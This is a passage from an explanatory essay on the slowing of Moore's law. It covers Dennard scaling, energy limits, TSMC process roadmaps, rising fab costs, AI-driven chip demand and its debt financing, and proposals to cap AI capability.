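Twice as many transistors then fit into the same area, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gets no hotter. If a square centimetre of finished silicon costs the same as before, each transistor costs half as much. Computation per watt per dollar therefore rises 5.6-fold (1.4 × 2 × 2). From the early 1990s to the early 2000s, chipmakers came fairly close to following these rules.

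### Why small switches escaped the aircraft's problem

The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage both fall in proportion to size, so the energy falls with the cube of size, as Mead had calculated. Shrinking a switch to 0.7 times its size makes it faster and cuts its energy to about a third, whereas making an airliner faster required more fuel.

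A signal can shrink like this because it only has to represent yes or no. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, compares the signal to a pile of sand on a table. Someone can keep halving the pile until one grain is left, and anyone can still see whether there is sand on the table. Doubling the number of components on a chip 25 times multiplies it by 33 million, but manufacturing equipment only has to become about 5,800 times as precise.

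In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kelly noticed that every example of exponential improvement he could find involved making things smaller, where energy mattered little. When he wrote that in 2009, energy had already become the main problem in chip design.

### What broke in the mid-2000s

Dennard's rules work only if voltage falls along with size, and he noted in his paper that not all of a transistor's voltages could. Heat jostles the electrons in silicon. At room temperature the jostling is equivalent to about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor, so some electrons always get through a switch that is supposed to be off. How many get through depends on the threshold, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. At best, leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold, so lowering it from 300 to 180 millivolts would make a transistor leak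 at least 100 times as much.

As a result, supply voltages hardly moved from the 130-nanometre generation onward, after falling from 5 volts in step with transistor size since the mid-1990s, according to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). Current also leaked through the gate's insulation once it was less than about seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Chipmakers solved the insulation problem in 2007 with materials such as hafnium oxide, which work as well in a thicker layer, but they found no similar fix for the threshold voltage.

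If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 70% cuts the energy per switch only to 70%. If the transistor also runs 1.4 times as fast, it uses as much power as before, and since twice as many fit into the same area, the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. Even if the speed stays the same, the heat per square centimetre rises 1.4-fold.

Chips could tolerate little more heat, because designers had been raising clock speeds faster than transistors were speeding up. Heat per unit of area had grown about 30-fold even while voltages were falling. It peaked at around 100 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 70 on the filament of a household light bulb, and above that level chips were very hard to cool. Clock speeds, which had grown 1.8-fold every two years in the late 1990s, levelled off at a few gigahertz in the 2000s.

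### Computing's sound barrier

In 2009 Carl Anderson of IBM told a conference that aircraft performance had grown exponentially until aircraft reached the speed of sound, and that Moore's law was about to end too. The comparison fits clock speed well, because going faster became much more expensive near a physical barrier and manufacturers settled below it, as airlines did.

But chipmakers could still get more computation without more speed. A slower transistor can work at a lower voltage, and the energy per operation falls with the square of the voltage. If halving a processor's speed lets its voltage drop by 30 percent, each operation takes about half the energy, and two such processors do the work of the original for about half the power. So chipmakers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Enlarging a single core had also become a poor use of transistors. By a rule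 of thumb from Fred Pollack of Intel, a core with twice the area is only about 1.4 times as fast.

Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be split among them. A program that has to do 5 percent of its work in sequence can never run more than 20 times as fast as on one core, however many cores it gets. Better design kept raising the speed of single tasks, but by about 1.4-fold every two years, down from 2.3-fold in the late 1990s.

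Specialised chips offered another way round the barrier. Brooks explains that unusual designs had little chance while ordinary processors were improving quickly, because the ordinary ones soon overtook them. Graphics processors were the exception, since games needed more than an ordinary processor could give. They also suited AI, which requires many simultaneous multiplications. In a graphics processor, many arithmetic units share control circuits, so less of the chip's energy goes on overhead.

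The saving from specialisation is finite. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more could be saved in NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. If a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit work, it uses about ten times as many for each operation as the bare multiplier, and further specialisation can't save much more than that factor of ten.

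### What has slowed since

The names of manufacturing processes are a poor guide to transistor density, because the "2 nm" in a name no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. In Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, the physicist Richard Jones multiplied the smallest spacing between wires by the smallest spacing between gates to get the smallest possible area of a transistor. Density by this measure doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and a little more slowly until 2009. A new transistor shape kept the trend going for about another decade, but Jones finds that density levels off markedly at the "2 nm" generation.

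*Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* seems to contradict this, since it found that the density of logic transistors on finished chips nearly doubled every two years up to 2019. But that measure reflects more than closer spacing, which alone raised density by about 56 percent every two years in the 2010s. Engineers also redesigned circuits to pack them more tightly, for example by placing electrical contacts on top of the gates instead of beside them, and such changes raised density nearly threefold in all.

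More recent figures show a slowdown on both measures. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its N2 process in late 2025. Its next full generation, A14, should follow in the second half of 2028 and fit 23 percent more logic in the same area. At that pace, density would double about every nine years. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Henry Kressel reports a similar industry estimate of ten years.

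Gains in energy efficiency slowed earlier, around 2000. Sam Naffziger and Jonathan Koomey reported in Electronic Design in 2016 that the number of computations a machine performs per kilowatt-hour at full load doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1940s to 2000, and about every 2.6 years after that. Over ten years, the earlier rate gives an 80-fold gain and the later one a 14-fold gain. Laptops did better in everyday use, doubling their efficiency every 1.7 years, because manufacturers learned to switch off idle parts. Switching off idle parts helps much less with an AI chip that is busy most of the time.

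On-chip memory has come closest to a plateau. It keeps data next to the arithmetic units, and each bit takes a cell of six transistors. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process had the same area as in the 5-nanometre process before it, 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC's *Memory* gives the same figure for its 2-nanometre process, N2. Mark Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* explains that the company still fitted about 10 percent more memory into each square millimetre, partly by shrinking the circuits around the cells.

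When the rest of a chip shrinks and the memory doesn't, memory takes up a larger share of the area. WikiChip Fuse calculated that in a hypothetical chip with 40 percent of its transistors in memory, memory would cover about 18 percent of the area in TSMC's 16-nanometre process and nearly 30 percent at 3 nanometres. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* attributes the stall in shrinking memory to physical limits and variability, meaning small random differences between transistors that should be identical.

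The stall in memory density may be partly temporary. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* lists gains of 6 percent from 5 to 3 nanometres, 11 percent from 3 nanometres to N2, and a planned 28 percent for A14. If A14 meets its target, memory density will have risen by about 50 percent between 2020 and 2028, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it 16-fold.

The cost of a transistor also stopped falling as it used to. In Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, Jones dates the change to about 2011. Kressel writes that the cost has started to rise for the most advanced chips. According to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), wafer prices may rise by up to 20 percent in 2027. A 20 percent rise would cancel nearly all the saving from A14's higher density. This may be the most important slowdown for a forecaster, because prices no longer fall automatically with each generation.

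### The route manufacturers are taking

Engineers have changed the transistor's shape twice to control leakage. In the original flat design, the gate lay on top of the channel. From about 2011, manufacturers stood the channel up as a fin, with the gate on both sides. This gave the gate more control over the channel and cut leakage by orders of magnitude. In N2, the gate surrounds the channel completely, a design called gate-all-around.

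Chipmakers have also changed the light that prints the pattern. The smallest line spacing a machine can print in one exposure is half the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The deep ultraviolet machines of the 2010s used a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a spacing of about 71 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet machines with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33 can reach about 20 nanometres. Machines with a larger aperture exist, but TSMC doesn't plan to use them for any process through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), which suggests that printing isn't what limits TSMC at present.

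TSMC updated its plans at a workshop in Munich in November 2026:

| Process | Mass production | Gain that TSMC states |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | Around the end of 2026 | Up to 10% faster or 20% less power than N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power than N2P |
| A14 | Second half of 2028 | 14% faster or 23% less power than N2P |
| A13 | Second half of 2029 | 6% less area and 5% more efficient than A14 |
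| A12 | 2029 | 2.3 times the energy efficiency of N3P |

N2P is an improved N2, and N3P is a 3-nanometre process that TSMC has produced since late 2024. The figures for A14 and A13 come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), and those for N2U come from TSMC (2026). A16 and A12 move the power lines to the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. IT之家 reports that this mainly benefits large, power-hungry chips, so the demand comes from AI. The first chips made with A16 should appear about a year after production starts.

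Under Dennard's rules, one generation both made transistors 40 percent faster and halved their power. A14's customers must choose between 14 percent more speed and 23 percent less power. The figure for A12 is more impressive, but it covers about five years and includes better circuit design as well as better transistors. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every four years.

Further ahead, manufacturers expect to build upwards. In the 2023 edition of the industry's roadmap, which the engineering association IEEE publishes, Jones found one more big step for the transistor. In 2031, manufacturers would start stacking the two types of transistor that make up a logic circuit, roughly doubling density. After that, the roadmap projects more layers but no further shrinking.

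Stacking layers of transistors is a weaker substitute for shrinking them than the success of stacked flash memory suggests. A manufacturer has to make every layer, so stacking lowers the cost per transistor much less than shrinking does. Two layers of busy logic also produce twice as much heat per square centimetre of chip as one. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and its processor covers 8.1 square centimetres, so one layer may already give off up to 86 watts per square centimetre. Flash memory has less of a heat problem because its cells are idle most of the time.

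Manufacturers can also put more silicon side by side in one package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the numbers* (2026). This brings processors and memory closer together, but it doesn't make each square millimetre of silicon any better.

### The energy floor

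Physics sets a minimum for the energy of ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so each one takes 7 × 10^-13 joules, enough to pay for erasing about 250 million bits.

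Computing still seems to have a lot of room to become more efficient. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that efficiency could improve by a factor of 100 billion. Koomey, in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, calculated that engineers had achieved a factor of less than 100,000 of that by about 2011, which would leave a factor of more than a million.

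Conventional chips can't get anywhere near Landauer's minimum, though. A switch that random heat must almost never flip needs 10 to 100 times as much energy, an operation takes many switches, and the wires between them need charging too. Ho and colleagues added these costs up for a chip that its designers had optimised for efficiency alone:

E = QN + CLNV²

E is the energy of one four-bit operation. They gave each term a range:

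| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch a transistor | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| N, transistors switched and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| L, length of wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

With the middle value of each range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each need about 5 × 10^-17 joules. Ho and colleagues sampled the ranges many times and estimated a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which puts the limit between 40 and 1,000 times what the H100 achieves.

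A 200-fold gain is a little under eight doublings. Conventional chips would reach the limit in about 2043 if each doubling took 2.7 years, the recent pace for graphics processors, and in the 2050s if each took four years, the pace of TSMC's plans.

The estimate is optimistic because it covers mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the much longer ones to memory. It also depends on improvements that the industry doesn't expect soon. The IEEE's 2022 roadmap projects that by 2037 the spacing between gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres, the voltage will fall to 0.6 volts, and the capacitance of wires won't change. Putting those values into the formula, with 300 transistors per operation, gives about 11 times the H100's efficiency. A forecaster could reasonably plan on a tenfold improvement by the late 2030s and treat 200-fold as what the technology might eventually reach.

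Lower precision adds to this, but chips have already made most of that gain. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers saves up to 16-fold, and NVIDIA's Rubin runs more than ten times as fast that way.

The minimum energy that computing requires also sets a minimum price for it. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If manufacturers gave such chips away, computation would become only about 11 times cheaper. Any further fall in price would require more efficient chips or cheaper electricity.

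### Light and reversible logic

Ho and colleagues limited their estimate to conventional electronics, so a different kind of machine could do better. Light is a good candidate for carrying data. Sending a signal along a wire takes energy to charge the wire, and longer wires take more, whereas a glass fibre carrying light doesn't need to be charged. The possible saving is large, because fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 picojoules, while the arithmetic on it takes only about 0.15. Companies already sell optical links that replace copper between chips.

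Using light for the logic itself is much harder. Beams of light pass through each other without effect, so one beam can't easily switch another. The components are also large. The infrared light in optical links has a wavelength of several hundred nanometres inside silicon, while the H100's transistors sit about 100 nanometres apart. Speaking in 2009, Anderson named stacked chips, accelerators and optical computers as candidates for the next round of growth. Accelerators now do most of the world's AI computation and stacked chips are in mass production, but optical computers have not replaced electronic ones for any important AI work.

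Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, which applies only to erasing information. A reversible circuit would erase nothing and keep enough intermediate results to run backwards. It would also recover the energy from the charge on its wires instead of losing it as heat, which requires moving the charge slowly. In the ideal case, taking ten times as long over each step wastes a tenth as much energy.

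Slow chips do less work, though. At the H100's prices, running ten times slower would mean buying ten chips for $300,000 instead of one for $30,000, to save less than $3,000 of electricity. Reversible computing would make sense if chips became very cheap, or if a data centre couldn't buy more power. Engineers would also have to redesign their circuits from scratch. Jones argues that conventional chips improved so fast that they crowded out alternatives like these, which could mean they have more potential than their record suggests. But none of the alternatives is far enough along to count on before the 2040s.

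### Why earlier end dates were wrong

Like IBM's forecasts of 1978 and 1988, other predictions put the end of Moore's law too early. Moore expected it to end at the 250-nanometre generation, which the industry passed in 1997. In 2009 the industry analyst Len Jelinek predicted that the law would stop driving chip manufacturing after 2014. He was nearly right about cost, though not about density.

Predictions like these usually go wrong because forecasters mistake a limit of the current method for a limit of chips in general. In printing, the clearest case, manufacturers had planned to bring in extreme ultraviolet light at the 65-nanometre generation, but it wasn't ready until 7 nanometres. In the meantime they distorted their masks to cancel out the blurring of the light, and split each pattern into several coarser ones that they printed in turn. Together, these let them print lines more than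 four times as close together. Similarly, the industry's own roadmap predicted in the early 2000s that leakage would soon account for most of a chip's power, but better insulation and the fin-shaped transistor brought it under control.

The limit Dennard pointed out in 1974 has held up much better. It comes from the chip's temperature, not from how the chip is made, and new materials and shapes have not removed it. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts, some twenty years after they stalled near 1 volt.

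Today's claims that Moore's law is ending also rest on better evidence than IBM's did. In 1978 and 1988 density was still growing at full speed and the end was a prediction, whereas the slowdowns in footprint, memory and cost have already happened. In 2009 Craig Barrett of Intel said the industry could keep shrinking transistors for another 10 to 15 years, until between 2019 and 2024. That forecast looks good in hindsight, since Jones dates the significant slowdown in density to 2020.

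## Checking whether money, research effort and demand will last

Chips could become perhaps ten times as efficient by the late 2030s, but only if the work remains profitable for chipmakers. Airliners stopped getting faster although engineers could build much faster ones, mostly because of cost and because passengers were satisfied with existing speeds, and partly because of the law. Cost, satisfied customers or the law could also stop computing from improving.

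### More research for each doubling

Transistor density kept doubling every two years partly because companies kept putting more people to work on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how many more. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 35 percent a year, which is a doubling every two years with continuous compounding. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts the researchers behind this growth by dividing the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the average income of university graduates. A company that spends $1 billion when graduates earn $100,000 therefore counts as having 10,000 researchers. The total rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate hardly changed, so research productivity, or growth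 per researcher, must have fallen by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

The result depends on which spending counts. The last column below spreads each fall over the 21.5 doublings that fit into those 43 years.

| What counts as research | Fall in productivity | Extra research for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 14% |
| Only the share that patents link to semiconductors | 8-fold | 10% |
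| Broad count, with conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 16% |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 31% |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of a young company that did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. The other three figures are similar when expressed per doubling.

By these numbers, flat research budgets would slow progress gradually rather than stop it suddenly. Suppose companies froze research at a level that just sustained a two-year doubling, and each further doubling still took 14 percent more work than the last. The doubling time would lengthen to about 3.4 years after a decade and about 6 years after three decades.

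Critics have challenged both halves of the measurement. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that whether research productivity has fallen depends on what one idea is assumed to achieve. Bloom and his co-authors assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that a doubling now adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as one did in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that a doubling takes more people.

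This objection matters for the paper's title but not for a forecast of Moore's law, because Moore's law is a claim about percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title.

The objection to the head count is more relevant. Guzey and colleagues show that four adjustments could reverse the result. Counting only semiconductor research cuts the 18-fold increase to 8-fold. If half of that research went into solar cells, sensors and other products, the increase falls to 4-fold. If the most talented engineers also left for software companies, so that the average researcher had a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears. If older companies also became twice as bad at using ideas, chip ideas would have become easier to find. Only the first adjustment rests on data about chip companies, and Guzey and colleagues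 say they don't believe that last conclusion. In their reply, Bloom and his co-authors asked whether anyone really thinks the number of equally good researchers was the same in 2005 as in 1975.

A newer challenge comes from patents. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, that number has risen about 50 percent since 1977, and the number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar has roughly tripled. Breakthrough patents are those that resemble later patents but not earlier ones. The 2026 paper also found that the link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its productivity had stayed fairly steady, but that firms' average growth after accounting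 for their patents had declined.

These findings are consistent with the 18-fold rise in chip research, because engineers may produce as many inventions per dollar as before while each adds a smaller percentage to density. Kressel thinks density is too narrow a measure, because designers have moved on to other bottlenecks, such as the delay in passing data between chips. He also worries that talk of limits could discourage the best students from entering the field, which would make the limits arrive sooner.

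### The price of a factory

Research is only part of the cost of a new generation of chips. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) report in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory rose 11 percent a year for 25 years, to about $7 billion in 2017. Including process development, the cost rose 13 percent a year, while chip sales grew only 5 percent a year.

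For a while, companies covered the difference by taking over the sales of competitors that gave up. The number of manufacturers with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 by the mid-2010s, and one of those four then dropped out. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if the trends continued, the market could support only one manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They took this as proof that the trends could not continue, and expected manufacturers to release new processes much more slowly.

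Factory costs kept rising. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a factory producing about 50,000 wafers a month would cost $20 billion for 3-nanometre chips and $28 billion for 2-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. The two processes entered production about three years apart, so the estimated cost rose 12 percent a year, close to the old trend. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that each unit of capacity at TSMC's Arizona site cost 38 to 55 percent more for 3-nanometre chips than for 5-nanometre ones. Wccftech's *TSMC Initiates Work on the 'World's Most Advanced' Chip Fab* puts the estimated cost of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre project in Taichung, Taiwan, at $48.5 billion.

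The market, however, is no longer growing at only 5 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2026 sales to rise 44 percent in dollars. The company took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter, so a $28 billion factory costs less than two months' revenue. It spent about 30 percent of that quarter's revenue on factories and equipment, and its operating profit was still 58.7 percent of revenue. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment this year, and *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports plans for at least four more factories in that state.

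Thompson and Spanuth were right about costs and concentration, but money has not run short, though it still could. If sales growth fell back to 5 percent a year while costs kept rising by 13 percent, the cost of each generation relative to sales would double about every nine years.

Even with this much money, TSMC is not using the newest lithography machines for its A14 process, partly to control costs, according to analysts cited by TrendForce. Airlines made a similar choice when they kept flying slower than sound.

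### When devices became good enough

In his 2014 talk *Web Design*, Cegłowski argued that demand would run out. He said computing was running into the same rising costs, unexpected harms and satisfied users that had stopped aircraft from getting faster, and that the industry was in denial about the end of exponential growth. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like the internet of 2014.

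Cegłowski's best evidence was that people were choosing weaker computers. They were moving from desktops to laptops and from laptops to phones, which had slower processors and less storage, and they didn't mind. They wanted better screens, longer battery life and faster connections. About a quarter of desktops still ran Windows XP, an operating system from 2001. He thought that Intel could probably build a 20-gigahertz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but that too few people needed either.

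For phones and laptops, this has held up well. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. Americans replaced their smartphones after 23 months on average in 2014 and after 31 months in 2018. Thompson and Spanuth, who collected these figures, explain them much as Cegłowski does: when processors improve slowly, developers write fewer programs that need a new machine.

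His forecast failed because AI created new demand for chips. He had described a simulated worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art in simulating intelligence, and said that serious researchers considered progress in AI slow and linear. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, supplied 68 percent of TSMC's revenue (about $32 billion) and smartphones 21 percent (about $10 billion), according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

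The new customers also tolerate more heat than the old ones would. Cegłowski recounts that Intel gave up on a 7-gigahertz processor because it produced 150 watts of heat. An H100 can draw more than four times that much power, and its buyers install the cooling it needs.

Demand for AI may also be harder to satisfy than demand for faster travel, where each doubling of speed saves fewer hours. A company that doubles the number of chips running its AI agents can have them do about twice as much work, so it has a reason to keep buying chips as long as customers will pay for that work. Demand still has limits, but the number of people with a good enough phone is no longer a good way to estimate it.

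### A fast lane and a slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth's main argument is about how sales of ordinary processors had paid for better ones. Early buyers financed a better processor, which attracted more buyers, whose money financed the next one. For most products this cycle ends fairly soon, when improvement becomes too hard or the market stops growing. It lasted decades for processors because almost every program could use them, so the military, offices and people playing games all helped pay for the same progress.

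The loop can also run backwards. If general-purpose processors improve more slowly, people replace them less often, manufacturers have less money to develop the next generation, and improvement slows again. Customers who can use specialised chips then have a reason to switch, which further shrinks the market for general-purpose processors.

A simple calculation shows why they leave. Suppose a specialised chip is twice as fast as an ordinary processor at one job. When ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year, they caught up in less than two years. At 8 percent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, catching up takes nine years. The owner of the specialised chip therefore has much longer to recover the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a company would have to make for the investment to pay off:

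| Advantage of the specialised chip | Ordinary processors improve 48% a year | Ordinary processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

AI was well suited to the move to specialised hardware, and Thompson and Spanuth expected uses like it to improve quickly. They expected other uses to improve slowly because specialised hardware would help them little, their market was too small, or their users could not act together to order a chip. Improvement of 48 percent a year gives a 50-fold gain over ten years, while 8 percent a year gives about a twofold gain. Computing could therefore level off decades earlier for some uses than for others.

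The split has happened, but AI chips have gone further than the argument implied. They now have their own cycle, in which AI companies' orders finance the next generation of chips and better chips make new AI products possible. TSMC makes phone processors on the same processes as AI chips, so phones still benefit from factories that AI customers largely pay for, but phone makers also have to pay the prices those customers bid up.

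### Who pays now, and how the money could stop

NVIDIA's results show how much the loop depends on data centres. In November 2026, NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres supplied about 93 percent of the revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion. NVIDIA can easily pay for its next chip out of profits like these, but the profits depend on customers who are increasingly borrowing to buy.

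The largest of these customers are the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run huge networks of data centres. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It projected that about half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

A year later the Bank gave a sharper warning. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before and around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, quote the Bank describing the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".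 The Bank also thought share prices depended heavily on AI companies earning the profits investors expected.

"Circular" means that the same companies are suppliers, lenders and customers. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has guaranteed obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain, which has led to talk of a "Bank of Nvidia". If a customer that NVIDIA has backed runs out of money, NVIDIA could lose the sale and also have to pay what it guaranteed. The hyperscalers also have commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, and their total exposure exceeds $4 trillion.

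Funding could fail if AI revenue turns out lower than investors expected. Lenders might then demand higher interest or refuse to lend, and trouble at one company might make them wary of similar projects elsewhere. The hyperscalers would then cut their orders for chips, NVIDIA would order fewer wafers, and TSMC would postpone factories. Some private credit funds have already become choosier about data centre deals. If spending were $1 trillion a year and the borrowed half disappeared, it would fall to $500 billion.

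That would be a severe slump in the industry, but the technology could keep improving through it. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com crash, and took until 2004 to recover, but manufacturers still introduced new generations of chips during those years. A crash now would probably reduce the number of chips sold much more than their quality, at least at first. If sales stayed low for a decade, the effect on quality would be lasting, because chipmakers would have to spread the rising costs of research and factories over a smaller market.

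### Neighbours, bans and agreed limits

The ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States applied along the whole route, so an airline could not avoid it by moving an airport. Data centres also bother their neighbours, through noise, demand for power and water, and sometimes higher electricity bills. By March 2025, Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, had counted $64 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the United States, most of them delayed rather than blocked.

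But a developer that is refused in one county can often build in another, because sending the results of a computation by cable is cheap. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter conditions. In the meantime, developers began building across the strait in Malaysia. Local refusals raise costs and cause delays, but they could stop growth only if they spread to most places with enough power.

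Neighbours may also change their minds if they can make money from a project. *TSMC Reboots 1.4nm Chip Fab Plan As Local Resistance Evaporates* (Leong, 2026) describes how landowners in Taiwan dropped their opposition to a TSMC expansion for economic reasons. People under the path of a supersonic aircraft lacked that incentive because they had no land to sell to the airline.

National or international limits could do more, and some people building AI now propose them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits in steps, and would have to show adequate safeguards for each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

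Such a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for completing tasks, because that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

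The FAA had a similar problem in 1973. It had no workable limit on noise, so it banned supersonic flight, even for quiet aircraft. Kaplan objects to something closer to the opposite error, a rule that dangerous systems could pass. Governments could instead limit the computation used in a training run, which is easier to measure, but better methods would gradually let companies do more within the same limit.

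A limit on AI ability would not directly stop chips from improving, because companies could still want more and better chips to serve customers with existing models. But it could remove part of the reason for ever larger training runs, and with it some of the money for new chips. No agreement to limit AI ability exists yet, and companies could raise or abandon a limit much faster than engineers could get around a physical one. Forecasters should therefore treat deliberate limits as a separate scenario, since the hardware record gives no evidence of how likely they are.

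### Computers that help design chips

Computers have helped to design their successors for decades, which guns and aircraft did not do. Cegłowski recounts that engineers made more than 75,000 technical drawings for the Boeing 747 by hand and built a full-scale plywood model to check that the parts fitted together. Engineers could not lay out the billions of transistors on a chip by hand.

Faster computers help engineers design better chips, but progress has still become harder. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processors became about 400,000 times as fast after 1971. Chip engineers could use those processors, yet each doubling of density kept taking more research. AI could help more than earlier design software did because it can take over some of the researcher's own work, including deciding what to try.

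AI tools have produced measured gains in computing. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. It also made an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. In September 2025, Jim Chang of TSMC told a conference that AI design tools had completed a task in five minutes that took a designer two days. OpenAI's agents are also succeeding more often at the company's own research tasks, but this is less direct evidence because those tasks concern AI rather than chips.

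A large gain in one step can be a small gain overall. The 23 percent improvement cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent, because the routine accounted for about a twentieth of that time. Similarly, suppose a generation of chips takes three years, one for design and two for everything else. If AI made design ten times as fast, the generation would still take 2.1 years, and even instant design would only reduce that to two.

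Much of "everything else" happens in factories. Builders have to put up the plant and install the machines, each wafer takes months to go through the production steps, and engineers have to run finished chips for long periods to see how they age. AI can help choose better experiments or find faults sooner, but a wafer still has to go through every step. TSMC plans to begin trial production of its A14 process in 2027, the year before mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

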